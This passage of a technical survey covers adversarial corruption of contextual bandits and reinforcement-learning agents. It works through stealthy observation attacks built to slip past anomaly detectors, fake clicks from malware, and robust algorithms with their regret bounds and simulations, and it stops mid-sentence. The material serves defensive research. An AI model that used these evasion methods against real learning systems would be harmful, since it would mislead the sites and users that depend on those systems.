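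An attacker who stays hidden usually does less damage. Franzmeyer and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that observes which of two states it is in and takes one action. The rare state has probability 1/3 and the common one 2/3. The agent's expected return is 1 without an attack, 0 under an unconstrained attack, and 1/6 under a perfectly hidden one. These returns imply that a wrong action reduces the reward by 2 in the rare state and by 1/2 in the common one. If wrong actions earn 0, the right ones earn 2 and 1/2, and the unattacked return is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

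An unconstrained attacker always displays the opposite state, so the agent is always wrong and gets 0. But the rare state then appears in two-thirds of the episodes instead of one-third, and a test on that share would notice after about 17 episodes. To stay hidden, the attacker must go on displaying the rare state exactly a third of the time. The most harmful way to do that is this:

| True state | Displayed state | Share of episodes | Return |
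|---|---|---|---|
| rare | common | 1/3 | 0 |
| common | rare | 1/3 | 0 |
| common | common | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The average is 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The attacker must leave a third of the episodes unchanged because there are too few rare ones to swap with. If the two states were equally likely, as in the news example, it could reverse every episode and still stay hidden.

In some environments, an undetectable attack can't do any harm. *Illusory Attacks* describes a small maze with two equally likely starting points, where the attacker can swap the labels of the starting points without leaving a trace. In a modified version of the maze, the sequence "up, right" leads to the goal from either start, so an agent that ignores its observations and performs this sequence can't be fooled. Similarly, a learner is safe from context attacks to the extent that it can do well without contexts, but a site where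 this is possible has little need for a contextual bandit.

### Tests with a detector and with people

Franzmeyer and colleagues tested the idea on four standard simulations. In CartPole the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, in Pendulum it swings a pendulum upright and holds it there, and in HalfCheetah and Hopper it makes a simulated robot run or hop forward. The detector had learned from clean runs how observations normally follow one another, and the researchers set its threshold to flag about 3% of unattacked episodes.

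The table gives the agent's average reward and, in brackets, the share of episodes that the detector flagged. The ordinary attack, SA-MDP, limits the size of each change but not its plausibility. The nearly hidden attack has the same size limit and also tries to keep the sequence plausible. The perfectly hidden attack has no size limit.

| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Nearly hidden | Perfectly hidden |
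|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −761 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught almost every ordinary attack, but it flagged hidden attacks at about the same rate as honest episodes, within half a percentage point. It still flagged 76–100% of episodes when the ordinary attack's changes were a quarter of the size. The size of a change is therefore a bad measure of how visible it is, because a large change that fits the rest of the sequence can be much harder to notice than a small one that doesn't.

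Ten graduate students also flagged ordinary attacks far more often than nearly hidden ones, but they were less accurate than the detector. They watched an introductory video of CartPole and Pendulum, then marked which of 42 short clips seemed to show a different system. They marked 81% of clips with ordinary SA-MDP attacks, 32% with nearly hidden attacks, and 34% with no attack. This is better evidence that people can see ordinary attacks than that they can't see hidden ones. The evidence for the latter is weak because there were only ten participants, they wrongly marked about a third of the clips with no attack, and the CartPole clips were only ten frames long.

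### What an observed reward would have revealed

The agents in these experiments could not see their own rewards. Franzmeyer and colleagues assume this and call it typical of real-world deployment. Developers train a robot in a simulator that scores every step, then deploy it in places where nobody measures its rewards. A contextual bandit, by contrast, receives a reward in every round and could not learn without one.

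If an agent sees its true rewards, they are part of its history. An attack that leaves the distribution of histories unchanged therefore also leaves the expected total reward unchanged, so it does the agent no harm. This means a harmful context attack can't be perfectly hidden from an agent that observes its true rewards and knows the distribution of histories without an attack.

In the one-step example, the perfectly hidden attack would be obvious at once, because the agent expects a reward of 2 whenever the display shows the rare state but gets 0. The attacks in the simulations would be almost as obvious. An agent that had scored 500 points in CartPole could hardly overlook an average of 30. CartPole gives one point for each step the pole stays up, so an agent that could count its steps would have a strong clue even without seeing the reward. Only Hopper's perfectly hidden attack, which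 lowers the average from 958 to 679, might take more than a few episodes to confirm. Franzmeyer and colleagues mention earlier work that detects attacks by comparing the reward an agent obtains with the value it had estimated in advance.

However, an observed reward helps only if the agent knows what reward to expect, and a learner that has been under attack since its first round doesn't. Franzmeyer and colleagues prove that for every context attack there is an uncorrupted environment, with a hidden state, that produces the same observations and rewards. A learner with no clean data therefore can't distinguish a context attack from an uncorrupted environment that is less predictable. In the two-type example, the uncorrupted equivalent is a site whose readers click on the right article 85% of the time.

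The attacker may also be able to falsify the reward so that it matches the corrupted context, for example by faking clicks from an infected device. Or the reward may arrive too late to help detect the corruption, as in a health app where it takes months to establish whether someone has stopped smoking.

Some attacks benefit the attacker without lowering the reward. If two sellers offer equally good products, one of them can falsify the site's information about its visitors so that the site always recommends that seller's product. The other seller loses sales, but the visitors lose nothing and the average reward doesn't change, so a test on the site's rewards would not detect the attack.

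### Are context changes subtler than reward changes?

When discussing malware on one visitor's device, Garcelon and colleagues call context changes "more subtle and less easily detectable", but they do not test this opinion. Their analysis of an attacker who can reach all visitors suggests the opposite. They write that the reward attack that replaces unwanted rewards with noise is hardly detectable without prior knowledge of the problem, while the stretched contexts can be easy to find.

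The two-type example further supports their opinion. Erasing one click in eighteen lowers the right article's rate to 85%, as the 10% swap does, so either attack takes 362 rounds to detect. But the reward attack does no harm, because the right article still looks far better than the wrong one and the learner keeps choosing it. To change that choice, the attacker would have to push the apparent rate from 90% to below 40%, which the site could detect after about seven showings. A reward attacker therefore does no harm until it reverses the ranking of the articles, while a context attacker can do a little harm in a few rounds and stop.

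This advantage depends on the difference between the articles. If the click rates are 90% and 88%, the reward attacker needs to hide a drop of only two percentage points, which takes about 2,100 showings to detect. The reward attacker also has less to falsify as the learner abandons the better article, whereas every round that the context attacker influences adds to the evidence.

With a clean baseline and true contexts, a perfectly hidden reward attack is harmless too, because the learner sees the same contexts and rewards as it would without the attack and so makes the same choices. Neither attack can therefore do harm without leaving evidence when a site knows what honest data look like and observes its rewards. The attacks differ once the site stops observing rewards. A reward attack has no effect on a learner that no longer updates, but a context attack still works and can be perfectly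 hidden. Garcelon and colleagues are right in that setting, for a stronger reason than the one they give.

For the infected visitor, the answer depends on what the site counts as a reward. Suppose the malware disguises the visitor's type at every visit, so that the click rate falls from 90% to 40%. If the site knows this person's earlier click rate, it can detect the change after seven visits by raising an alarm if four or fewer led to a click. That rule has a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, so a site with a million uninfected visitors would wrongly flag about 26,000 of them. Reducing that number to about one takes just under 30 visits per person.

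If the reward is a click that the malware can fake, even 30 visits may leave no evidence of the false context. Garcelon and colleagues give the difficulty of faking a purchase as a reason to attack the context instead. But a reward that the attacker can't change is also the best evidence that the context is false, so a shop with such rewards is the best placed to notice the attack.

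## How well can a learner make up for corrupted rewards?

A learner can limit the damage from false rewards without identifying them, if the contexts are true and it assumes an upper limit on the corruption budget C. The best methods then lose an amount proportional to C, on top of the regret they would have without an attack.

The examples below use a site with ten features (d = 10), a million visitors (T = 1,000,000) and an attacker who can add or erase 100 clicks (C = 100). The regret figures ignore constants and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting actual losses. By this measure, LinUCB's regret without an attack is d√T, or 10,000 clicks.

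### Why a wider confidence interval is not enough

LinUCB's uncertainty bonus is β × width, where width is √(xᵀV⁻¹x). The multiplier β accounts for noise but not corruption. The obvious fix is to increase β until the confidence interval covers both.

The error formula for reward attacks gives the size of the increase. A change cₛ to the reward in record s moves the prediction for an arm x by at most

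|cₛ| × width(xₛ) × width(x)

If λ = 1 and every context has length at most 1, then every width is at most 1, so all the changes together move the prediction by at most C × width(x). The learner therefore has to raise β from about √d to about √d + C.

Increasing β raises the bound on the learner's loss in every round. As long as the interval is valid, that loss is at most 2β × width, and the widths of the chosen arms add up to at most about √(dT). With the larger β, regret is at most about d√T + C√(dT). *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) uses a larger allowance of C√d, which gives a bound of order d√T + dC√T. In the example, a hundred false clicks make the last term a million clicks, which equals the number of visitors, so the guarantee is worthless. With the smaller allowance, the last term is still 316,000 clicks.

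The increase has to be so large because of rare contexts. Suppose 10,000 visitors had the same context, a vector of length 1. A hundred false clicks could move their estimated click rate by at most 0.01, but the widened interval allows for a shift of 1. It allows for the same shift in a context that the learner has seen only once, where a false click changes the estimate far more.

If the list of arms is fixed, the learner can avoid such records. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) introduces Robust Phased Elimination for this case. The method works in phases that double in length. In each phase it plays a well-chosen set of arms many times, averages each arm's rewards, and drops the arms that are clearly worse. With k arms and a known budget, its regret is about √(dT log k) + d^(3/2)C, so C no longer multiplies √T. A news site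 can't use this method because it can't make the same rare visitor return many times.

### Giving uncertain rounds less weight

He and colleagues solve the problem for changing contexts by altering the regression. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL, gives each round a weight

w = min{1, α/width}

where the width is that of the chosen arm and α is a fixed threshold. The regression formulas become

V = λI + Σ wₛxₛxₛᵀ

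θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ wₛxₛrₛ

The learner chooses arms as LinUCB does, but with this V and θ̂. It then computes the weight and adds the weighted record to both sums.

For noise of size 1, α should be roughly √d/C, which is about 0.03 in the example. A round with a width of 0.5 then gets a weight of about 0.06, while a round with a width of 0.02 counts fully. (The theorem's exact formula gives an α of about 0.04.)

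A false reward can now move the prediction for x by at most |cₛ| × wₛ × width(xₛ) × width(x). The weight keeps wₛ × width(xₛ) at or below α when the learner stores the record, and it stays there because widths shrink as V grows. All the false rewards together therefore move the prediction by at most αC × width(x), so β has to rise by αC instead of C. With α = √d/C, the increase is √d, about the same as the allowance for noise, so β roughly doubles however large C is.

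The price is that the learner gains less information from uncertain rounds and has to explore for longer. In every round with a weight below 1, the width equals w × width²/α. The sum of w × width² over all rounds is at most about d, so the widths of these rounds add up to at most d/α. Multiplying by β, which is about √d, gives d^(3/2)/α = dC. The rounds with full weight contribute d√T, as they would without an attack. Total regret is therefore

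d√T + dC

or 10,000 + 1,000 clicks in the example. A smaller α would reduce the increase in β but lengthen the exploration, and √d/C balances the two.

CW-OFUL improves less on earlier work if no single change can be large. He and colleagues compare it with an OFUL variant by Wei and colleagues, which has regret of about d√T + √(TΣc²). When every change adds or erases one click, Σc² equals C and the second term is √(TC), or 10,000 clicks. That is ten times the corresponding term for CW-OFUL, but the guarantee is still useful.

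The weights help most with rare contexts. In the earlier example with 99 common records and one rare one, weights with α = 0.03 cut the damage from a false reward in the rare record from 0.15 to 0.009. The damage from a false reward in a common record hardly changes and is at most 0.004.

Weighting does not always make the estimate more accurate. Suppose 1,000 records have the same context of length 1, and an attacker lowers 100 of their rewards by 1 each. Ordinary ridge regression is off by 0.10, whichever records the attacker picks. Weighted regression with α = 0.03 is off by about 0.02 if the attacker picks the first hundred, but by about 0.18 if it picks the last hundred, because records gain weight as the learner becomes more certain. Weighting does guarantee that no attack with C = 100 can move this prediction by more than 0.19, while the widened interval has to allow for 3.2.

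The learner does all this without detecting corruption. The weight depends only on contexts, so the learner can compute it before the reward arrives, and a true click gets the same weight as a false one in the same situation. The bound holds for any pattern of changes whose total is at most C, including the constant attacks that tests on an arm's history fail to detect. But the site never learns which clicks were false or whether anyone attacked it, and true rewards from rare visitors lose as much weight as false ones. The method also needs correct widths, and an attack on contexts can make them wrong.

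### Why no method can do much better

He et al. show that both terms in their bound are necessary, apart from logarithmic factors. For the first term, they cite a textbook result that every algorithm has some problem on which its expected regret is at least about d√T/28, even when no rewards are corrupted. The second term follows from an argument by Bogunovic et al.

Their example has d arms, each with its own feature, and no noise. One arm has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. The attacker changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner picks it. Until the learner picks that arm once more, it sees only rewards of 0 and cannot tell which arm is good.

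With ten arms and C = 100, the learner can try at most five arms 100 times or more in the first 500 rounds. If each arm is equally likely to be the good one, there is at least a 50% chance that the learner has tried the good arm fewer than 100 times and so has lost more than 400. Knowing C doesn't help, because the learner still has to try each arm about C times before ruling it out. In general, the loss is proportional to dC.

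When one arm is clearly best, corruption can account for a large part of the total regret. If the best arm leads by at least Δ in every round, He and colleagues prove that CW-OFUL's regret is about d²/Δ + dC. With Δ = 0.05, ordinary learning accounts for 2,000 lost clicks and corruption for 1,000.

### When the learner does not know the budget

In practice, the learner doesn't know the attacker's budget C, so it has to choose a value C̄ and set α to suit it. Regret is at most about d√T + dC̄ if C is no larger than C̄, but there is no useful guarantee if C is larger. He et al. suggest C̄ = √T, the largest value that keeps the bound of order d√T. In the example, this is 1,000 false clicks, or one for every thousand visitors, and it raises the bound from 10,000 to 20,000.

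A learner that is close to optimal on honest data can't do much better than this if the attacker sees each choice before changing the reward. Bogunovic and colleagues proved it for two dimensions, and He and colleagues extended the proof to any number. The argument compares two worlds:

- **Honest rewards.** Article A has a click rate of 25% and article B one of 12.5%. The learner's regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000 clicks. Each showing of B loses an eighth of a click, so the learner shows B at most 16,000 times.
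- **False rewards.** B's true click rate is 37.5%, but whenever the learner shows B, the attacker erases enough clicks to lower the rate to 12.5%. This costs a quarter of a click per showing, or at most 4,000 clicks in total.

The learner receives the same data in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. In the second world, it shows the wrong article at least 984,000 times and loses about 123,000 clicks. As in the attacks that promote a target arm, the learner's low regret contributes to its losses.

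With d features, the attacker needs a budget of only about R/d to hide the true value of at least one inferior arm, where R is the learner's regret on honest data. The learner spreads its limited exploration over many inferior arms, so it tries at least one of them only about R/d times. For an algorithm with the best possible regret, d√T, this budget is about √T.

A site can tolerate more corruption if it accepts worse results on honest data. If it accepts regret of T^(3/4), about 32,000 clicks instead of 10,000, CW-OFUL can use C̄ = T^(3/4)/d, or about 3,200 false clicks instead of 1,000. No algorithm with the same regret on honest data can tolerate a budget of a higher order, according to a proof by He and colleagues. If the budget is known, however, regret per round tends to zero whenever C grows more slowly than T.

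Errors in the linear model also count as corruption, so they may use up part of C̄ before anyone attacks. If the model is off by 0.001 in every round, the errors add up to 1,000 over a million rounds, which is the whole allowance. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't the best for such steady errors. Its loss is proportional to d times the total error, while specialised algorithms achieve √d times the total.

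The √T threshold depends on the learner rarely trying some arm. If contexts vary enough at random, the learner gathers information about every direction of the feature space anyway. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a greedy algorithm, which always picks the arm with the highest predicted reward, then has regret of about (√(dT) + C log T)/λ₀, even if it doesn't know C. Here λ₀ measures how much the contexts vary in the direction where they vary least.

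In an experiment with 25 arms, 5,000 rounds and C = 50, an attack reversed the sign of each expected reward. When the contexts didn't vary, regret was still rising steadily at the end. When they varied substantially, it had almost stopped rising. A news site with a wide range of visitors may therefore have some protection without a special algorithm, but one whose visitors are nearly all alike does not.

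### When the attacker must commit first

The attacker in the two-world example uses its budget only when the learner shows article B. If it had to commit to its changes before a randomising learner chose, it would have to prepare a reduction of a quarter of a click in every round to be sure of hiding B's true value. The budget usually counts prepared changes even when the learner shows another article, so over a million rounds the attacker would need a budget of 250,000 clicks instead of 4,000.

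Zhao and colleagues handle an unknown corruption budget C by randomizing. Their learner keeps several sets of estimates, each with intervals wide enough for a different amount of corruption (2, 4, 8 and so on), and uses the set for 2^ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). The set for 128, for example, is used in about one round out of 128, so on average it receives less than one of the attacker's 100 units. The attacker can't target those rounds because it commits to its corruption before the learner draws a set. However, the bound is of order dC²√T, which is useful only if C is well below T^(1/4), or about 32 when T is one million.

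He and colleagues get a much better result by combining their weights with a procedure by Wei and colleagues that selects among copies of a learner built for different budgets. Regret is then about d√T + dC without knowledge of C, even when C is far above √T. (C here is the larger measure, which includes changes to arms that the learner didn't pick.)

Committing first also helps a learner that knows the budget. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) summarise a result by Liu and colleagues for linear bandits that replaces dC with the smaller of dC and √d·C∞. Here C measures the changes to the chosen arms and C∞ the largest changes to any arm. If d is 10 and both C and C∞ are 100, the loss from corruption falls from 1,000 clicks to about 316. Liu and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds.

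*Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* covers contexts that depend on earlier ones, such as the position of a moving vehicle. The learner's choices must not influence the contexts, and the effect of past contexts must fade quickly. For each possible θ, the learner calculates the average context it would choose if that θ were the true parameter. It treats these averages as a fixed list of arms, so it can use algorithms designed for unchanging arms. It also delays each update, so that the current context is nearly independent of the data used to compute the current estimate.

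When the budget is unknown and the attacker commits first, this approach has regret of about d√T + d^(3/2)C. The paper compares this with an older bound of d^4.5√T + d⁴C, which is too large to be useful in the example. But the combination that He and colleagues describe already has a smaller corruption term and needs no assumption about how contexts arise. The paper's experiments also included no false rewards, so the approach's practical benefit against corruption is untested.

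| Method | Is C known? | Attacker | Regret bound | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider interval (Zhao and colleagues) | yes | commits first | dC√T | 1,000,000 |
| Several sets of estimates (Zhao and colleagues) | no | commits first | dC²√T | 100,000,000 |
| Weighted regression (He and colleagues) | yes | sees the choice | d√T + dC | 11,000 |
| Weighted regression with C̄ = √T (He and colleagues) | no, but at most √T | sees the choice | d√T | 20,000, counting both terms |
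| Weighted regression with selection among copies (He and colleagues) | no | commits first | d√T + dC | 11,000 |
| *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* | no | commits first | d√T + d^(3/2)C | 13,200 |

A value above a million means that the bound guarantees nothing, because the site can't lose more than one click per visitor.

### How the methods do in simulations

Bogunovic and colleagues tested Robust Phased Elimination without giving it the attacker's budget, C = 150. The test used five features, 50 fixed arms and 40,000 rounds. When the budget is unknown, the algorithm makes a large allowance for corruption in early phases and a smaller one later. The researchers therefore delayed the attack until the allowance had fallen below the attacker's budget, but attacked LinUCB and Thompson sampling from the start.

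Average regret at the end was similar for all the algorithms, but their worst runs differed. In the two worst of ten runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still growing in proportion to time, because the attack had permanently misled them. The regret of Robust Phased Elimination had levelled off even in its two worst runs.

The tested algorithm used much smaller constants than the proof requires. With the proof's constants, the theorem for unknown budgets would cover a total corruption of less than 0.1 in this experiment, not 150. At this scale, the simulation is therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

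In another of their tests, which used film ratings from MovieLens, three ordinary learners (LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the greedy algorithm) all recovered, probably because the films were varied enough. Each of the 20,000 rounds offered 30 films drawn at random from 1,682, and C was again 150. Garcelon and colleagues' reward attack succeeded on MovieLens, but their attacker had no fixed budget and could keep changing rewards until the end. Bogunovic and colleagues caution that stronger attacks than theirs may exist.

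### Rewards with extreme values

These results assume that noise rarely produces extreme values. That is true of clicks but not of customer spending, where a few huge orders can dominate the data. A real huge order and a falsified one can look the same, so the learner has to limit the influence of both.

The algorithm in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* combines Huber's penalty with weights. It divides each residual by a scale σ before applying the penalty, and makes σ larger in uncertain rounds. Because a record's influence is proportional to 1/σ², uncertain rounds count for less. The part of σ that handles corruption gives a weight of order √d/(C × width), as in CW-OFUL. This weight limits the effect of false rewards in rare contexts, while Huber's penalty caps the influence of large residuals caused by extreme noise.

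The regret bound depends on how extreme the noise η is. If the noise has finite variance, the bound is again about d√T + dC. If only the average of |η|^(1+ε) is finite, for some ε below 1, both terms grow by a factor of T^((1−ε)/(2(1+ε))). For ε = 0.4 and a million rounds, that factor is about 19, so each unit of false reward can add about 19 times as much regret.

The simulations used ten features, 20 random arms per round and 5,000 rounds. The attacker reversed the sign of the expected reward until its changes added up to its budget of 100, and each result was an average over ten runs. With noise of finite variance, the new algorithm had about the same regret as an earlier one by Yu and colleagues but ran several orders of magnitude faster, because it updates its estimate from the latest record instead of refitting to all past records. With noise of infinite variance, the earlier algorithm's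 regret grew almost in proportion to time even without an attack. The new one kept learning in both cases, although the attack increased its regret. This is a limited test of robustness, since the attacker followed a simple rule and used up its budget early.

### Beyond linear rewards and unlimited stock

*Taming the Monster Every Context* replaces the linear model with any class of reward functions that the learner can fit by regression, and its analysis also covers corrupted rewards. It uses coverage instead of width. Coverage measures how much two candidate functions can disagree about an arm when they nearly agree on the data the learner expects to collect. For linear functions, it is essentially leverage. The learner refits its model only about log T times, each time using data from the latest period alone, so a false reward eventually drops out of the regression. The main results assume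 that contexts are independent draws from one distribution, which CW-OFUL does not require.

Wang and colleagues add limited resources to the problem, such as an advertiser's money or a shop's stock. Each action earns a reward and uses some of the resource, and an attacker can falsify the record of either. Suppose the records repeatedly show an expensive advertisement as cheap. The learner then misjudges its cost, as it would misjudge a falsified reward, but it also overestimates how much money remains. It may keep spending when it should stop, and more accurate estimates of future costs can't undo the overspending.

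The learner sets a price on each resource, subtracts the predicted cost from the predicted reward, and widens its intervals to allow for corruption. It stops before recorded spending can exceed the budget. True spending can still exceed the budget, but by no more than the total amount the attacker hid. If false records hide $500 of advertising costs, the learner overspends by at most $500.

The method needs an upper limit Γ on the corruption, which counts changes to rewards and, with a fixed weight, changes to recorded resource use. The attacker must also choose its changes before the learner's random draw. If the learner's own choices provide enough information about every action, regret over T rounds is about √T + Γ, treating the number of relevant features as fixed. If the learner must be forced to explore, the bound is T^(2/3) + ΓT^(1/3). For a million rounds and Γ = 100, these come to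 1,100 and 20,000. In the second case, corruption is multiplied by a power of T, as it was with the widened interval. A version for unknown corruption incurs a further penalty for comparing different values of Γ on the same data.

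## How well can a learner make up for corrupted contexts?

Under a reward attack, a learner that repairs its estimate of θ has solved nearly the whole problem, because the contexts it sees when it chooses are true. A context attacker can mislead even a learner that already knows θ exactly. In the earlier example of a site with two visitor types, a visitor clicks the right article 90% of the time and the wrong one 40% of the time. False rewards don't hurt a learner that knows these rates exactly, because it no longer needs rewards. But if an attacker swaps the visitors' labels in 100 of 1,000 rounds, a learner that trusts the labels shows the wrong article 100 times and loses 100 × 0.5 = 50 clicks on average.

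Knowing about the attack doesn't help the learner. If the attacker picks the rounds at random, each label is still right 90% of the time, so the best policy is still to follow it.

### How large is the loss when θ is known?

If θ has length at most 1, a learner that knows θ and trusts the displayed contexts loses at most the attacker's budget C over all rounds. A change of length 0.1 to an arm's context shifts its predicted reward by at most 0.1. The learner therefore picks a worse arm only if the changes to that arm and the best arm have a combined length at least as large as the difference between their true rewards. That difference is the learner's loss for the round, and the combined lengths add up to at most C over all rounds.

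No learner can do much better. Suppose there is one feature, with θ = 1, and two articles have true contexts of 0.6 and 0.4 in random order. The attacker displays both as 0.5, which uses 0.2 of its budget. The learner can only guess, so it loses 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. With a budget of C = 100, the attacker can do this in 500 rounds, and the site loses about 50 clicks. In the worst case, then, the unavoidable loss is between C/2 and C, where C counts changes to all arms.

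That loss is small if the budget is small, but it becomes large if contexts are unreliable in every round, as in an example by Guo and colleagues. The true context is 0.2 or −0.2 with equal probability, and one arm's coefficient is 1 while the other's is −1, so the sign of the context determines the better arm. The learner sees 1 or −1 instead, with the right sign only 60% of the time. Even if it knows both coefficients, it picks the wrong arm in 40% of rounds and loses 0.4 each time. Over a million rounds it loses 160,000, and more data would not reduce the average loss.

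### One bound for both attacks

Ding and colleagues gave the first regret guarantee against an attacker who adapts its context changes to the learner's behaviour. The guarantee builds on their error bound, which applies to both corrupted contexts and corrupted rewards. Under that bound, an attack with budget C adds at most γC to the multiplier β in the learner's confidence interval. If the learner knows an upper limit C′ on the budget, it can run LinUCB with β + γC′ in place of β.

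The proof first measures regret as if the displayed contexts were true. Under a reward attack they are, so the proof ends there. Under a context attack, it then converts the result to the true contexts, which adds at most C for the reason given above. The two bounds are

reward attack: Regret(T) ≤ (2β + γ(C + C′))·γ√T

context attack: Regret(T) ≤ (2β + γ(C + C′))·γ√T + C

With C′ close to C, both are of order d(C + 1)√T. Ding and colleagues ran their experiments with ten features, a million rounds and a budget of 100, the same values as in the earlier example with false clicks. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then 1,010,000 for rewards and 1,010,100 for contexts. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no learner can lose more than a million, and neither bound guarantees anything. (With the theorem's constants, both are around 50 million.)

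Better analysis could not remove all of this. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives an example in which a learner that widens the interval loses at least about √(CT), even if it knows C. There is one feature, and θ = 1. In the first C rounds the context is 1, but the attacker makes the rewards look as if θ were −1. Afterwards, every context is small, for example 0.01. Each uncorrupted record adds only 0.01² = 0.0001 to the sum of context times reward, so for C = 100 it takes a million rounds to cancel the false records. The learner can lose on the order of 0.01 in each of these rounds, or 10,000 in total. The example corrupts rewards, but a context attacker can create the same records by displaying a true context of −1 as 1, which uses 2 units of its budget each time.

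### When the learner does not know the budget

Without knowledge of C, the learner has to find a suitable C′ by trial. Ding and colleagues' algorithm, RobustBandit, does this in two layers:

1. The top layer keeps a weight for each candidate budget: 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to the most that an attacker could spend.
2. It draws a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights. The bottom layer then runs the widened LinUCB with that C′ for a fixed number of rounds, called an epoch.
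3. The top layer updates the candidate's weight according to the total reward in the epoch, using a standard bandit algorithm called EXP3.
4. The bottom layer discards its records, and the next epoch begins with a new draw.

Each restart erases the attacker's effect on the estimate, along with all the honest data. The top layer uses rewards to judge candidates, so corrupted contexts are easier for it to handle than corrupted rewards. An attacker who corrupts contexts can make a candidate perform badly, but the recorded rewards still show how badly it performed, which they may not if the attacker can falsify them.

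The algorithm does not need to know which attack it faces, provided that the number of arms is finite. Its regret bound is about

√d·(C + 1)·T^(3/4) + d^(3/2)·C·T^(1/4)

At the experimental settings the bound is 10.2 million, ten times the largest possible loss. The budget C would have to be below about 9 for the bound to fall under a million. With C = 100, the run would have to last about ten billion rounds before the bound guaranteed anything. The epoch-length formula also gives only about 45 epochs in a million rounds, so the top layer can try each of its 28 candidates only once or twice, which is little evidence for picking the best.

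RobustBandit did better in experiments than these figures suggest. It had lower regret than LinUCB, Thompson sampling and a greedy algorithm on simulated data, MovieLens and Netflix ratings. A variant that never restarts did best, though it has no guarantee. The paper describes only two attacks, both on rewards. One replaces the reward with random noise, and the other lowers it to just below that of the worst arm. The caption of the results mentions attacks on "rewards and context", but the paper specifies no attack on contexts. The experiments are therefore evidence about reward attacks, and only the theorem supports robustness to context attacks.

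*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reports that, even against false rewards, the widened LinUCB did not perform well with the recommended value of C′, so the researchers also tested tuned versions.

### Treating a false context as a false reward

For rewards, the weighted regression of He and colleagues reduced the guarantee in this example from a million clicks to 11,000. It gives less influence to records from situations in which the learner is uncertain. Whether it also works for contexts is an obvious question, but in 2024 Kleine Buening and colleagues knew of no study of adversarial context corruption except that of Ding and colleagues. The following argument is a derivation from the two papers' results and not a published theorem:

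1. A false context has the same effect on the regression as a reward corruption of −uᵀθ. If θ has length at most 1, these apparent corruptions add up to at most C.
2. CW-OFUL, the algorithm of He and colleagues, lets the contexts vary in any way from round to round. Its guarantee should therefore hold with the displayed contexts in place of the true ones. Measured on the displayed contexts, regret is at most about d√T + dC.
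3. Converting to the true contexts adds at most C, as in the proof of Ding and colleagues.

The total is about

d√T + dC + C

which comes to 11,100 in the example.

| Method | Is C known? | Bound for false rewards | Bound for false contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened LinUCB (Ding and colleagues) | yes | 1,010,000 | 1,010,100 |
| RobustBandit (Ding and colleagues) | no | 10,200,000 | 10,200,000 |
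| Weighted regression (He and colleagues) | yes | 11,000 | 11,100 (derivation) |

An attack on contexts can distort the widths that determine the weights, so the learner may appear to have seen many visitors of a certain kind when it has not. The argument still holds because the proof uses the widths only to limit how far each stored record can pull the fitted model, and the stored contexts are the right ones for that purpose. The widths no longer measure how much information the learner has about its real visitors, but Step 3 accounts for that difference.

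The derivation needs the noise in the reward to be independent of the displayed context. This is reasonable for clicks, since a visitor decides whether to click only after seeing the article. An attacker who could foresee clicks would be much stronger. Whenever two articles were nearly tied, a tiny change to the context would decide which one the learner showed. The attacker could use this to have article A shown only to visitors who would not click on it, making A's observed click rate far lower than its true rate with very small changes to the context vectors. Ding and colleagues allow the attacker to know the noise, but their proof uses a standard inequality that requires the displayed context to be fixed before the noise is drawn. Their context bound therefore seems to need the same assumption.

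If the derivation is right, weighted regression would defeat the stretching attack of Garcelon and colleagues in a long enough run. That attack steers ordinary LinUCB with a total change that grows only as the cube of log T, so dC would become negligible compared with T. This still requires that the true contexts satisfy the linear model and that the learner has a valid upper limit on the budget.

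The dC term is also hard to avoid when the attacker can predict the learner's choices. In the earlier lower bound for rewards, each of d arms has its own feature, and the attacker hides the only good arm by erasing its reward. A context attacker can do the same by swapping the good arm's displayed context with a worthless arm's when the learner is about to pick the good arm. The learner then picks the worthless arm, because it is shown with the good arm's context, and gets 0. Each swap uses about 2.8 units of the budget, so an attacker with C = 100 can do this 35 times. The learner would have to try every arm about 35 times before ruling it out, so its loss is again proportional to dC.

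If the learner randomises, this attacker has to choose the false context before it knows which arm the learner will pick. The false context fixes the apparent reward corruption for every arm, so this attacker resembles the weaker kind of reward attacker, who commits first. The bound from He and colleagues for that weaker attacker holds without knowledge of C. It may carry over too, but someone would have to check that selecting among copies of the learner still works when an attacker chooses the contexts. It is simpler to assume a budget of √T, which is 1,000 in the example. By the derivation above, regret is then at most about 20,000 + C, as long as the true budget is no larger than √T.

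*Taming the Monster Every Context* measures corruption by the number of corrupted rounds, C, not the size of the changes. Its choice of exploration parameter implies an extra loss of about √(D·C·T), where D is its measure of coverage. With D = 10 and 100 corrupted rounds out of a million, this is about 32,000. The bound is weaker than the one derived above, but it holds however much the attacker changes the contexts in those rounds.

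### Subtracting random error

All these bounds become useless if the total change to the contexts grows in proportion to T, as it does when a sensor adds a little noise to every reading. To correct for such random noise, Guo and colleagues assume that the error in the context averages zero, is independent of the past, and has a known covariance matrix Σₑ. This matrix gives the variance of the error in each feature and how the errors in different features vary together.

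Statisticians have a standard correction for this case. Squaring a noisy context inflates the average of x̃x̃ᵀ by Σₑ, which is what causes attenuation, so the correction subtracts it again:

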